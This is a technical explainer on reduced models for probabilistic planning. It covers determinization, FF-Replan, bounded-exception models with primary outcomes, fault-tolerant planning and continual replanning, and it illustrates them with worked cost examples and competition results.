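# Reduced planning models: primary outcomes, bounded exceptions and the choice of simplification for each state

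## Planning with uncertain outcomes and the single-outcome shortcut

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a warehouse robot, can choose actions that lead to a goal. Planning becomes much harder when actions have uncertain outcomes, such as when a gripper may drop a block, a truck may end up in the wrong town or a tire may go flat. A planner that prepares for every such event may still be computing when the agent needs to act. The planner can instead use a reduced model, a simplified version of the problem that includes only some of the outcomes, and make a new plan if something else happens. The simplest reduced models keep only one outcome per action, which removes chance from the problem.

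### The stochastic shortest path problem

The standard model for such tasks is the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), a kind of Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. A state $s$ describes the whole situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action $a$ and incurs a cost $C(s,a)$, which is positive except at the goal. One of the action's possible outcomes then occurs by chance and determines the next state $s'$. The transition probability $T(s'|s,a)$ is the chance of reaching $s'$ from $s$ by taking $a$. The agent begins in a start state $s_0$ and finishes when it enters any goal state. The full model is this original problem, with every outcome of every action and its true probability.

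A solution is a policy, a rule $\pi$ that assigns an action to each state. A policy differs from a list of steps because it also covers what to do after a step goes wrong. Its expected cost from $s$ is the average total the agent would pay over many attempts that start there. An optimal policy has the lowest expected cost, written $V^*(s)$, and these lowest costs satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

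The expression in brackets is the cost of acting now plus the average cost of what remains. Taking the minimum selects the action with the smallest sum. The value at a goal state is 0.

Suppose a traveler can cross a river in two ways. The bridge costs 3 and always works. Wading costs 1 and works half the time; otherwise the current pushes the traveler back to the starting bank. The minimum expected cost $V$ from that bank satisfies $V = \min\{3,\; 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.5\,V\}$. If wading is the better action, then $V = 1 + 0.5V$, so $V = 2$. This is less than 3, so the traveler should keep wading until it works.

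The unknown value appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration, the basic solution method, starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. In the river problem, a first guess of 0 gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2.

### Dead ends and the price of failure

All this works only if the agent can be sure of eventually reaching the goal. *Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration* (Pineda, 2019) gives the two usual conditions. First, there must be at least one proper policy, which is a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Second, any other policy must have infinite expected cost from each state where its probability of reaching the goal is less than 1. Wading is proper in the example above because, although it may fail many times, the probability that it fails forever is zero.

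Now suppose the current drowns the traveler instead of sweeping them back to the bank. The problem then has a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Costs there accumulate without limit, so its value is infinite and value iteration never converges. If there is a bridge, the traveler can still identify it as the only option with a finite cost. Without a bridge, every crossing that risks drowning has infinite expected cost, so the equation gives a 1 percent risk the same value as a 99 percent risk.

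The common repair is a cap $D$ on the cost of any state, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, put on a formal footing. Whenever the expected cost of carrying on would be $D$ or more, the agent pays $D$ and gives up:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ D,\; \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big] \Big\}$$

Capping every state's expected cost at $D$ prevents a state that can reach the goal from being rated worse than a dead end. This can happen if $D$ is charged only at dead ends. Suppose a state's only action costs $\epsilon(D+1)$, reaches the goal with a tiny probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leads to a dead end. Without the cap, the state's expected cost is $D + \epsilon$, which is more than the dead end's cost of $D$.

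With $D = 4$, wading has an expected cost of $1 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 3$, the same as the bridge. Wading has the lower expected cost when $D$ is below 4, and the bridge does when $D$ is above 4. Kolobov and colleagues use these numbers to show that two policies can tie in expected cost although one always reaches the goal and the other does so half the time. They also prove that every problem has a threshold for $D$ above which the optimal policies are those that make reaching the goal as likely as possible, with cost as the tie-breaker. They know of no principled way to choose $D$, though they found it easy to guess by inspection, and 500 was high enough on all their test problems. $D$ is therefore a penalty for failure that a person chooses, and any expected cost reported for a problem with unavoidable dead ends depends on it.

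### Why large problems are hard

Value iteration updates every state, and there are usually too many for this to be practical. A problem described by $n$ yes-or-no variables has $2^n$ states. Pineda gives the example of a wildfire on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell is either burning or not, which has more than $10^{30}$ states. Describing the problem compactly does not remove the difficulty in general. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) note in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that even deciding whether a plan exists, given a compact description, is EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the description.

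Heuristic search improves on value iteration by working outward from the start state. It needs an estimate of each state's cost that never exceeds the true cost. A state that looks bad even on this optimistic estimate never enters the best policy found so far, so the algorithm need not examine it closely. The literature on reduced models often uses two algorithms of this kind, LAO* and LRTDP. LAO* grows a graph of the states that the currently best actions can lead to, and passes updated costs back through it. LRTDP simulates runs from the start state, updates the states it visits, and labels those whose values have converged so that later runs can stop there.

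Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that LAO* and LRTDP can both find optimal policies, and that the time they take depends heavily on how many states are reachable. Solvers have become faster since. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024) compares LRTDP with CG-iLAO*, a newer relative of LAO*, on puzzles about driving with few spare tires. On the hardest of four puzzles, CG-iLAO* succeeded in all 50 runs and took 1,223 seconds of processor time on average. LRTDP with the same heuristic succeeded in 45 runs, which took 1,667 seconds on average. But an optimal method still has to find an action for every state that its policy might reach, and each unlikely outcome opens another branch of such states, which a planner can avoid by removing that outcome from the model.

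### Two ways to take chance out

A determinization is a reduced model without chance. The most-likely-outcome form keeps the most probable outcome of each action and deletes the rest. If driving to the next town causes a flat tire with probability 0.15, driving never causes one in this model.

The all-outcomes form keeps every outcome by splitting each action into several, one for each outcome. Each new action always produces its outcome. Driving becomes two actions, "drive and arrive with good tires" and "drive and arrive with a flat", and the planner may use whichever helps.

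Either way, what remains is a classical planning problem, in which a plan is simply a sequence of steps. Researchers had spent years building fast programs for such problems. One of them was FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, and FF-Replan is a thin layer on top of it. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it runs:

1. Before acting, it converts the problem into a determinization. This happens once.
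2. It calls FF to find a plan from the current state to the goal.
3. It traces the plan through the determinization and stores each state on the way together with the action planned for it.
4. It carries out the planned action in the real problem and observes the state that results.
5. If that state is in the store, it carries out the stored action. If the state is a surprise, it goes back to step 2 and plans from there.

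The loop ends at the goal. Nothing in it weighs one risk against another, and the resulting behavior carries no guarantee of quality.

### The 2004 competition

The International Planning Competition held its first probabilistic track in 2004, and the track has continued under various names, including the *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* (2023). Ten planners from seven groups took part in the first one (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005, *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*). A server simulated the world. It sent the planner a state, received an action, drew an outcome at random and sent back the new state. The entrants faced twenty problems they had not seen before and had 15 minutes per problem to complete 30 runs.

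Most entrants solved Markov decision processes directly, but FF-Replan, which used the most-likely-outcome form, won overall. The runner-up was mGPT, a heuristic search planner by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner. According to *mGPT* (2011), the planner ran LRTDP with a heuristic multiplied by five, and switched to another algorithm where the heuristic was too poor.

The mix of problems explains much of the result. Fourteen of the twenty came from Blocksworld, where the agent stacks blocks that slip onto the table with probability 0.25, or Boxworld, where trucks deliver boxes and get lost with probability 0.2. A mistake in these domains delays the agent a little, but it can always try again. In Yoon and colleagues' table, FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 runs on 12 of these 14 problems, while mGPT did so on 5. FF-Replan seems to have fallen short on the other two because FF ran too long.

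The results were different on the other six problems. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30 for both forms of FF-Replan and for mGPT. Yoon and colleagues added the all-outcomes results after the competition.

| Problem | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tireworld, no roadside help | 7 | 7 | 16 |
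| Tireworld, roadside help at a price | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | not attempted |
| Zeno Travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Tireworld without roadside help shows the mechanism most clearly. The shortest route has nine steps, each with a 0.15 chance of a flat tire, and a flat without a spare is a dead end. Younes and colleagues calculate that a planner that takes this route and ignores spares succeeds with probability $0.85^9 \approx 0.23$. FF-Replan succeeded 7 times in 30, which matches that figure. The best policy takes a longer route past the spare tires and succeeds with probability 0.57. mGPT came close, succeeding 16 times in 30.

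The organizers concluded that adding noisy failures to a classical problem does not make an interesting probabilistic one, because plain replanning handles it very well. Yoon and colleagues agreed, and offered their own system as a baseline that they hoped others would soon beat. But when they ran the all-outcomes form of their system on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered, it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains.

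### Two standing complaints

The most-likely-outcome form ignores less likely outcomes, however costly they are. In the river example, if $D$ is 500 and wading ends in the dead end with probability 0.4, the expected cost of wading is $1 + 0.4 \cdot 500 = 201$, against 3 for the bridge. The determinization drops drowning because it is not the most likely outcome, so wading appears to be a sure crossing at a cost of 1, and the planner chooses it. Replanning cannot help once the traveler is in the dead end, because no plan leads out of it.

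The single-outcome shortcut can also remove favorable outcomes. In Zeno Travel, boarding a plane takes repeated attempts that each succeed with probability 1/20. The most likely outcome of an attempt is that nothing happens, so the most-likely-outcome determinization contains no plan, and the form of FF-Replan that uses it scored 0 there. On the 2006 problems, this form succeeded in at most 7 percent of runs in four of the nine domains, while the all-outcomes form succeeded in more than half.

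The all-outcomes form has the opposite fault of treating an unlikely good outcome as something the agent can choose. If the probability of drowning rises to 0.99, the most-likely-outcome form keeps drowning as the result of wading and sends the traveler to the bridge. The all-outcomes form still contains an action "wade and arrive" at a cost of 1, and a planner that minimizes cost will take it, although the true expected cost is 496. The form does guarantee that FF-Replan will choose an action only if it begins some sequence of steps with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal, but that chance can be arbitrarily small.

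Yoon and colleagues raised both objections themselves. As a partial remedy, they tried simulating each available action several times, letting FF-Replan take over from there, and picking the action with the best average result. This significantly improved results on Exploding Blocksworld but required many more calls to the planner. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, examined the wider question of which problems replanning fails on. Pineda and Zilberstein instead changed the model so that a few primary outcomes of each action can occur freely, while all other outcomes count as exceptions, which can occur only a fixed number of times.

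## Models that limit how many exceptions can occur

*Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) defines a family of models that ranges from single-outcome determinization to the full model. A person or program first chooses which outcomes of each action are primary. The planner then accounts for at most $k$ exceptions (non-primary outcomes) in any one course of events, and assumes that only primary outcomes will occur after the $k$th.

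### The definition

An action $a$ has possible outcomes $e_1, \dots, e_m$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. The set $P_a$ of its primary outcomes has at least one member and at most $l$, the primary-outcome limit. Each state of the reduced model is a pair $\langle s, j \rangle$, where $s$ is a state of the full model and $j$ is the number of exceptions that can still occur. The agent starts in $\langle s_0, k \rangle$, and $\langle s, j \rangle$ is a goal whenever $s$ is one. The actions and their costs are the same as in the full model.

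Only the transition probabilities change. Let $s'$ be the state that outcome $e_i$ leads to. While $j$ is above 0, every outcome keeps its true probability, and an exception lowers the counter by one:

$$T'(\langle s', j' \rangle \,|\, \langle s, j \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } e_i \in P_a \text{ and } j' = j \\ p_i & \text{if } e_i \notin P_a \text{ and } j' = j - 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

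When $j$ is 0, exceptions disappear and the primary outcomes share all the probability:

$$T'(\langle s', 0 \rangle \,|\, \langle s, 0 \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p'_i & \text{if } e_i \in P_a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \quad p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{e_h \in P_a} p_h}$$

The fraction renormalizes the probabilities, scaling them up so that they again sum to 1. If an action has outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first two are primary, their probabilities at $j = 0$ become 0.625 and 0.375. The definition allows any positive numbers that sum to 1, but Pineda and Zilberstein use this scaling throughout.

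$M_l^k$ denotes a model with exception bound $k$ and primary-outcome limit $l$. Many models can share the same $k$ and $l$, because the two numbers do not specify which outcomes are primary. The 2014 paper counts exceptions up from 0 to $k$ and the 2019 paper counts down from $k$ to 0, but this is only a difference in notation.

A made-up example shows how the two parameters differ. Suppose each attempt to board a plane succeeds with probability 1/20, so boarding takes 20 attempts on average. If success is the only primary outcome and $k = 0$, renormalization raises its probability from 1/20 to 1, and the planner's estimate is one attempt. With $k = 1$ the estimate is $1 + 0.95 \cdot 1 = 1.95$ attempts, because a second attempt cannot fail in the model. With $k = 3$ it is still only about 3.7. If both outcomes are primary, which requires $l = 2$, the estimate is exactly 20 even with $k =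 0$. A bound on exceptions therefore suits events that happen once or twice, but works badly for an ordinary event that keeps recurring.

With the opposite labels, the primary outcome is that nothing happens. Each successful boarding then uses up an exception, so a trip that needs more than $k$ boardings cannot reach its goal in the reduced model. Pineda and Zilberstein note more generally that a reduced model can contain dead ends that the full model does not have.

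### Fewer reachable states in a larger model

The reduced model has $k + 1$ copies of every state, so its full state space is larger than the original's. But the time LAO* and LRTDP take depends mainly on the number of reachable states, and removing exceptions at $j = 0$ can make most states unreachable.

A task might have 20 steps, each with one primary outcome and one exception. If each sequence of outcomes ends in a different state, the full model has $2^{20}$ possible end states, which is more than a million. With $k = 0$, the reduced model has one end state. With $k = 1$ it has 21, because the single exception may come at any of the 20 steps or not at all. It has 211 with $k = 2$ and 1,351 with $k = 3$.

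The saving is smaller in real problems, because different courses of events often lead back to the same state. A driver who slips and recovers may be in the same place, at the same speed, as one who never slipped. The full model has a single state for both drivers, but the reduced model has two because their counters differ, and the planner has to solve both. These extra copies can cancel the saving. On one of the simulated racetracks that Pineda and Zilberstein used as tests, planning with $k = 3$ took longer than planning with the full model.

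### Where determinization fits

Setting $k = 0$ and $l = 1$ gives a determinization, because the counter starts at 0 and each action keeps only its primary outcome, which renormalization gives probability 1. The original FF-Replan uses the member of $M_1^0$ in which every action's primary outcome is its most likely one. With $r$ actions of $m$ outcomes each, there are $m^r$ ways to choose the primary outcomes. Making every outcome primary restores the full model for any value of $k$.

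The all-outcomes determinization is not in the family for any $k$ or $l$, because it lets the planner choose an action's outcome. In the family's models, the probabilities of an action's remaining outcomes sum to 1, and the planner has to accept whichever one occurs. For example, if driving may or may not end in a flat tire and both outcomes are primary, the planner still faces the risk of a flat, and no way of labeling the outcomes can make "drive and arrive with good tires" a separate action.

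The racetrack problems show how much this matters. The planner chooses how to change the car's speed in two directions, and there is a small chance that the change is off by one unit in one direction. The action "do not accelerate" therefore has unlikely outcomes that accelerate the car in each direction it might need to go. A planner that uses the all-outcomes form can plan to drive the track without ever accelerating on purpose, counting on the right error each time. On three tracks, Pineda and Zilberstein measured costs of more than twice the optimum for this form.

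### A robot beside a road

An example shows how the labels and the counter affect a decision. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a sidewalk next to a street. The slide probabilities in this example come from that paper, and the costs are hypothetical. The robot has one stretch to cover. Going fast has a cost of 1, and the robot slides into the road with probability 0.1. Going slowly has a cost of 3 and lowers that probability to 0.02. Recovering from a slide has a cost of 50 and takes the robot to the end of the stretch.

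The true expected cost is $1 + 0.1 \cdot 50 = 6$ for going fast and $3 + 0.02 \cdot 50 = 4$ for going slowly, so the robot should go slowly. The table shows what it would choose under each reduced model.

| Model | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 4 | slow |
| $k=0$, "no slide" primary for both actions | 1 | 3 | fast |
| $k=0$, "slide" primary for both actions | 51 | 53 | fast |
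| $k=0$, "slide" for fast, "no slide" for slow | 51 | 3 | slow |
| $k=0$, "no slide" for fast, "slide" for slow | 1 | 53 | fast |
| $k=1$, $l=1$, any of these labels | 6 | 4 | slow |

Ignoring the slide and assuming it always happens both lead to the same wrong choice. Assuming it always happens adds 50 to both actions, so the difference between them stays the same. Neither model includes the advantage of going slowly, which is that a slide becomes five times less likely.

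Of the four determinizations, only the one with mixed labels picks the right action, and it does so by overstating the difference in cost between the actions, which it puts at 48 instead of 2. If going slowly cost 10, its true expected cost would be 11 and the robot should go fast, but the model with mixed labels would compare 51 for going fast with 10 for going slowly and still choose slow. So a set of labels that works for one set of costs may fail for another.

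With $k = 1$ the labels stop mattering, because the stretch contains only one chance event and the model handles it with its true probabilities. The approximation shows once there are two stretches in a row. Let "no slide" be primary. If the robot covers the first stretch without sliding, $j$ is still 1 and the plan is to go slowly on the second, at an expected cost of 4. If it slides on the first stretch, $j$ falls to 0. The planner then assumes that there will be no more slides and plans to go fast on the second stretch, at a cost of 1. For the first stretch, it therefore compares

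$$1 + 0.9 \cdot 4 + 0.1 \cdot (50 + 1) = 9.7 \quad \text{(fast)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad 3 + 0.98 \cdot 4 + 0.02 \cdot (50 + 1) = 7.94 \quad \text{(slow)}.$$

It correctly chooses slow, and its estimate of 7.94 is close to the true cost of 8. But the plan has the robot go fast on the second stretch exactly when it has already slid once. Pineda and Zilberstein have the agent replan when the counter reaches 0, so that it doesn't act on such assumptions for long. Here the robot could replan while it recovers.

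### Writing the counter into a problem description

An existing probabilistic planner can solve these models without modification if the problem description includes the counter. Pineda and Zilberstein showed in 2014 how to do this in PPDDL, a standard language for describing probabilistic planning problems. A user tags the primary outcomes in a file, and a compiler translates the file into a description of the reduced model.

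Their example is a car that gets a flat tire with probability 0.4 each time it moves. The flat is the tagged outcome. In simplified notation, the tagged action looks like this:

```
drive from A to B
    requires   car at A, road from A to B, tires good
    always     car is now at B
    chance     0.4  tire goes flat   [primary]
```

PPDDL lets an author leave out the case in which nothing further happens, so the remaining 0.6 does not appear. The compiler treats such an unlisted case as an exception. For $k = 1$, a single yes-or-no fact is enough to serve as the counter. This fact, `exc`, is false at first, which corresponds to $j = 1$, and becomes true when an exception occurs. The compiled action has a separate set of probabilities for each case:

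```
drive from A to B
    requires   car at A, road from A to B, tires good
    always     car is now at B
    if exc is false
               0.4  tire goes flat
               0.6  tire stays good, exc becomes true
    if exc is true
               1.0  tire goes flat
```

In this model, the exception is the good outcome, in which the tire survives a move. The plan allows for at most one such exception and is built for a flat on all remaining moves. It is therefore cautious, although the tire stays good more often than not.

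The tag is an extra fact that is true from the start, and a tagged outcome just sets it to true again. A planner that does not support reduced models can therefore use the file as usual and still reads the same problem.

PPDDL also allows one chance event to be nested inside an outcome of another, and the compiler then renormalizes each level separately. In Pineda and Zilberstein's example, the outer event has a primary outcome with probability 0.2, an exception with probability 0.2, and another primary outcome with probability 0.6 that contains a second chance event. This inner event has an exception with probability 0.25 and primary outcomes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.45. Once no more exceptions are allowed, the outer primary outcomes have probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and the inner ones 0.4 and 0.6. The three possible results therefore have probabilities 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, whereas scaling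 all three at once would have given about 0.31, 0.28 and 0.42. Renormalizing level by level redistributes a deleted outcome's probability among the other outcomes of the same chance event, which are likely to have similar effects.

Pineda and Zilberstein tested the compiler by running LAO* on compiled models with $k = 1$ and $l = 1$ for 30 problems from the 2008 planning competition. The planner solved many of the problems. Pineda and Zilberstein judged its results to be on par with published figures for leading planners, but they made no direct comparison.

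### A count is not a probability

The bound $k$ limits the number of exceptions in the model, not the level of risk. RFF, a planner that Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes published in 2010, limits risk directly. It starts from a determinization and adds states to its plan until the probability that the agent will reach a state without a planned action falls below a threshold. Pineda and Zilberstein set this threshold at 0.2 in their tests of RFF.

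The bound $k$ gives no such assurance, because the chance of exceeding it depends on the problem. Suppose that $k = 1$, so a plan allows one exception. If the plan has 10 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an exception, the chance of more than one is about 0.4 percent. If each step has a 25 percent chance, as with the slipping blocks in Blocksworld, it is about 76 percent. The chance also increases with the number of steps, and is about 26 percent for 100 steps with a 1 percent chance at each.

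Every exception also counts the same, however much harm it does. A block that slips onto the table uses up one exception, and so does a robot that slides into traffic or a tire that unexpectedly stays good. The planner does account for harm while $j$ is above 0, because it then weighs every outcome by its true probability and cost, which is why the robot with $k = 1$ goes slowly. But the plan leaves out any exceptions after the first $k$, however bad they are. RFF's threshold has a similar gap, since it limits how often the agent leaves the plan but not how harmful the consequences can be.

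### Plans that survive a set number of faults

The idea of limiting the number of failures comes from a branch of planning whose models list the possible results of an action but not their likelihoods. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever happens, but many problems have no such plan. A weak plan needs only some chance of reaching the goal. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, proposed a kind of plan between these two. They reasoned that most uncertainty in practice comes from rare errors in otherwise predictable actions, but that hardly any action is free of them. They gave each action one primary effect and a set of secondary effects that represent its failures. An $n$-fault tolerant plan reaches the goal whenever at most $n$ failures occur. They compare it to a two-engine aircraft, which can recover from the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both.

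The construction is almost the same as the one Pineda and Zilberstein later used. It pairs each state with a count of the faults so far and allows secondary effects only while the count is below $n$. However, Jensen and colleagues require a plan to succeed whenever at most $n$ faults occur and prefer the plan with the shortest worst case, while planning with a reduced model minimizes expected cost. In the river crossing example, the bridge costs 3, wading costs 1 and failure carries a penalty of 500. Suppose that wading drowns the traveler with probability 0.001. A 1-fault tolerant plan must use the bridge, because one fault while wading is fatal. In a reduced model with $k = 1$, wading has an expected cost of $1 + 0.001 \cdot 500 = 1.5$, which is less than the bridge's cost of 3, so the planner chooses wading.

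A classical planner can search for a 1-fault tolerant plan by finding a route and then a recovery from each possible failure along it. Jensen and colleagues point out that this checks only one route. If some failure has no recovery, the planner has to find another route and start again, perhaps many times. Their algorithms work backward from the goal, and one of them builds the main plan and the recovery plan together, extending the recovery plan only as far as the main plan needs.

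*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) generalized the model and established its computational complexity. An action can have several primary effects, and every other effect counts as a specified number of faults, so a severe failure could use up more of the allowed total than a slight one. In the paper's example, a robot may get flat tires as it crosses a small map where two places each hold one spare. If the plan allows for no faults, the robot goes straight to the destination. If it allows for one, the robot picks up the spare on the way, and if it allows for two, the robot makes a detour to collect both spares before entering the risky part of the map.

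Domshlak's main result is that the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists depends on how many primary effects each action has. If each action has exactly one and the fault budget is fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. An algorithm can follow the single sequence of primary effects and call itself with a smaller budget for each possible fault. The fixed budget limits how many of these calls are open at once, so the algorithm needs little memory. If actions may have two primary effects, the problem becomes EXPTIME-hard, because the plan can branch at every step without using any of the budget. The result is about guaranteed success and does not directly apply to expected costs, but it suggests that increasing the number of primary effects from $l = 1$ to $l = 2$ may increase computation more than raising the fault budget $k$.

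He also proved that when every action has a primary effect and some fault-tolerant plan exists, there is one that takes the same action in a given state no matter how many faults have occurred. The optimal plan for the robot with two stretches lacks this property because its speed on the second stretch depends on the counter. Being less cautious once the model rules out further exceptions can lower the expected cost, but it does not help to guarantee success.

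Also in 2013, Pineda, Lu and colleagues introduced probabilities into this line of work. In *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty*, they described how likely various faults were and looked for plans that performed well given those likelihoods. Including every possible fault dramatically increased the number of reachable states and slowed LAO* badly, so they planned for a limited number of faults. The 2014 family of reduced models applies the same limit to any outcome that is not primary, whether or not it is a fault.

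More recent work also avoids probabilities. *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, 2023) defines a $K$-resilient plan as one that lets the agent still reach the goal as long as no more than $K$ actions fail. A failed action changes nothing, but the agent is not allowed to try it again. This rule suits lasting failures, such as a blocked road or a gas station that has run out of fuel, better than temporary ones, such as a block that slips. Because all failures have the same form, the user does not have to describe each one.

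Their algorithm, RESPLAN, finds an ordinary plan with a classical planner and then checks each state along it, starting near the goal. A state passes if the agent could still succeed from there with the next action unavailable and one fewer failure allowed. If a state fails this check, the algorithm looks for a plan that avoids it. Aineto and colleagues compared RESPLAN with MyND and FOND-SAT, two general planners for uncertain outcomes, which they ran on translated versions of the same tasks. The table shows for how many of the 136 problems each planner found a $K$-resilient plan within 30 minutes.

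| Failures allowed | RESPLAN | MyND | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K = 1$ | 85 | 19 | 13 |
| $K = 2$ | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| $K = 3$ | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| $K = 4$ | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The decline occurs because larger values of $K$ make the search longer and leave fewer problems with any solution. For $K = 3$ or more, no planner found a plan for any of the 106 problems from past planning competitions, and all the successes came from 30 problems that Aineto and colleagues had built with plenty of spare equipment. RESPLAN was weaker at recognizing that no plan exists. For $K = 4$, it proved this for 9 problems, while MyND proved it for 15. Rovetta is working on this weakness in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (2025), a doctoral project on the same algorithm. The project uses landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, to find an upper limit on how many failures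 a state can withstand.

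## Replanning when the exceptions run out, and what it costs

A plan made with a reduced model covers at most $k$ exceptions. If more occur, the agent needs a new plan, and if it has to stop and wait for one, it may lose the time saved by using a smaller model. Pineda and Zilberstein avoid most of this waiting through continual planning, in which the agent computes its next plan while carrying out the current one. Pineda and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that combining reduced models with continual planning could perform almost optimally, even when more faults occurred than the plan covered.

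### How the agent gets its next plan

The agent begins with an optimal plan for the reduced model, starting from $\langle s_0, k \rangle$. It then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal:

1. While $j$ is above 0, it carries out the planned action for $\langle s, j \rangle$ and observes the result. Each exception lowers $j$ by one.
2. When $j$ is 0, the plan still contains an action for the current state. The agent begins this action and at the same time starts to compute a new plan.
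3. When the action ends, the agent switches to the new plan and sets $j$ back to $k$.

The program listing in the 2019 paper starts the counter at 0, but the paper's text and cost formula both start it at $k$. The 0 is probably left over from the 2014 version, where the counter ran upward.

In step 2, the agent does not yet know where the current action will take it, so the new plan has no definite starting point. Pineda and Zilberstein solve this by adding a dummy start state $\hat{s}$ to the model. Its only action has zero cost and leads to each state $\langle s', k \rangle$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$, where $a$ is the action under way in $s$. Suppose a truck has no exceptions left and sets off for the next town, where it will arrive with good tires with probability 0.85 and with a flat with probability 0.15. A plan from the dummy state covers both outcomes, and the truck follows the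 part that applies. The dummy action can have zero cost because the agent is already committed to the real action, so the real action's cost does not affect any later choice.

The new plan begins at a separate start state rather than at $s$ itself, so that the agent is committed to the fixed action only once. Pineda and Zilberstein (2014) explain the reason in *Realtime Concurrent Planning and Plan Execution in Stochastic Domains*. A policy assigns one action to each state, so if the action were fixed at $s$, the agent would have to repeat it whenever it came back to $s$, even if a better one was available.

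They also prove that the agent may never reach the goal if the planner keeps improving a plan from the original start state while the agent always takes the action that plan currently recommends. An early, poor version of the plan may send the agent to a state that later versions avoid. Because later versions avoid that state, the planner may never work on it again. Planning from the states the agent may be in next removes this problem.

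### The last action before each new plan

The agent chooses its action at $j = 0$ using the part of the reduced model in which exceptions cannot happen. The new plan covers an exception during that action, but the choice of action did not take one into account. With $k = 0$ the counter is always 0, so the agent chooses every action without considering exceptions.

For example, with $k = 1$ and "no slide" as the primary outcome, the robot beside the road plans to go fast on the second stretch only if it has already slid once. If recovering from a slide is a separate action, the robot can replan in time and go slowly. But if the slide and the recovery form a single step, the robot reaches the second stretch with $j = 0$ and no new plan, so it goes fast even though going slowly would be better.

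### Calculating the exact cost

Continual planning systems often use rules of thumb to decide when to plan and when to act, so researchers have to measure their performance by running them many times. This algorithm's behavior is regular enough to calculate. Let $\pi_k$ be a universal plan, meaning an optimal plan that covers every state of the reduced model, not just those the agent is likely to reach. The agent never computes $\pi_k$, but each of its smaller plans agrees with it as long as the planner always breaks ties between equally good actions the same way.

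The agent's next action therefore depends only on $s$ and $j$. This makes its course through the full model a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and no decisions remain. Its transition probabilities are:

$$\Pr(\langle s', j' \rangle \,|\, \langle s, j \rangle) = \begin{cases} T'(\langle s', j' \rangle \,|\, \langle s, j \rangle, \pi_k(\langle s, j \rangle)) & \text{if } j > 0 \\ T(s' \,|\, s, \pi_k(\langle s, 0 \rangle)) & \text{if } j = 0 \text{ and } j' = k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

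The first line needs no correction because the reduced model uses the true probabilities while $j$ is above 0. In the second line, which describes the change of plans, the action comes from the model without exceptions, but its result follows the true probabilities $T$, and the counter returns to $k$.

The expected cost $V_{cp}$ then satisfies one equation for each state, with $a = \pi_k(\langle s, j \rangle)$:

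$$V_{cp}(\langle s, j \rangle) = C(s,a) + \sum_{\langle s', j' \rangle} \Pr(\langle s', j' \rangle \,|\, \langle s, j \rangle)\, V_{cp}(\langle s', j' \rangle)$$

This looks like the Bellman equation without the minimum, since the plan has already fixed the action. The value at the goal is 0. The continual-planning cost of the reduced model is $V_{cp}(\langle s_0, k \rangle)$. It is never less than the optimal cost $V^*(s_0)$, because the agent's behavior is one of the possible ways to act in the full model. The difference is the cost that the simplification adds.

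For the robot, treating a slide and its recovery as one step, the calculation is short. A stretch costs 4 on average if the robot goes slowly and 6 if it goes fast. With $k = 0$ and "no slide" primary, it goes fast on both stretches, which costs 12. With $k = 1$ it goes slowly on the first stretch (cost 3, with a 0.02 chance of a slide that costs 50), then slowly again unless it has slid:

$$3 + 0.98 \cdot 4 + 0.02 \cdot (50 + 6) = 8.04$$

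| Model | Planner's own estimate | Continual-planning cost |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 0$ | 2 | 12 |
| $k = 1$ | 7.94 | 8.04 |
| Full model | 8 | 8 |

The remaining 0.04 comes entirely from the last action before the new plan. The robot reaches that action with probability 0.02, and the cost of going fast there is 2 higher than the cost of going slowly.

This exact calculation needs a universal plan, which has to cover all $k + 1$ copies of every state. For $k$ above 0, that takes more computation than solving the full model by value iteration. The calculation is therefore a way to compare reduced models on problems small enough to solve, and an agent does not need it to act.

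### What the calculation assumes

The result is exact only if the full model is correct. If tires fail more often on real roads than in the model, $V_{cp}$ is the exact cost of driving in the model, but not on those roads.

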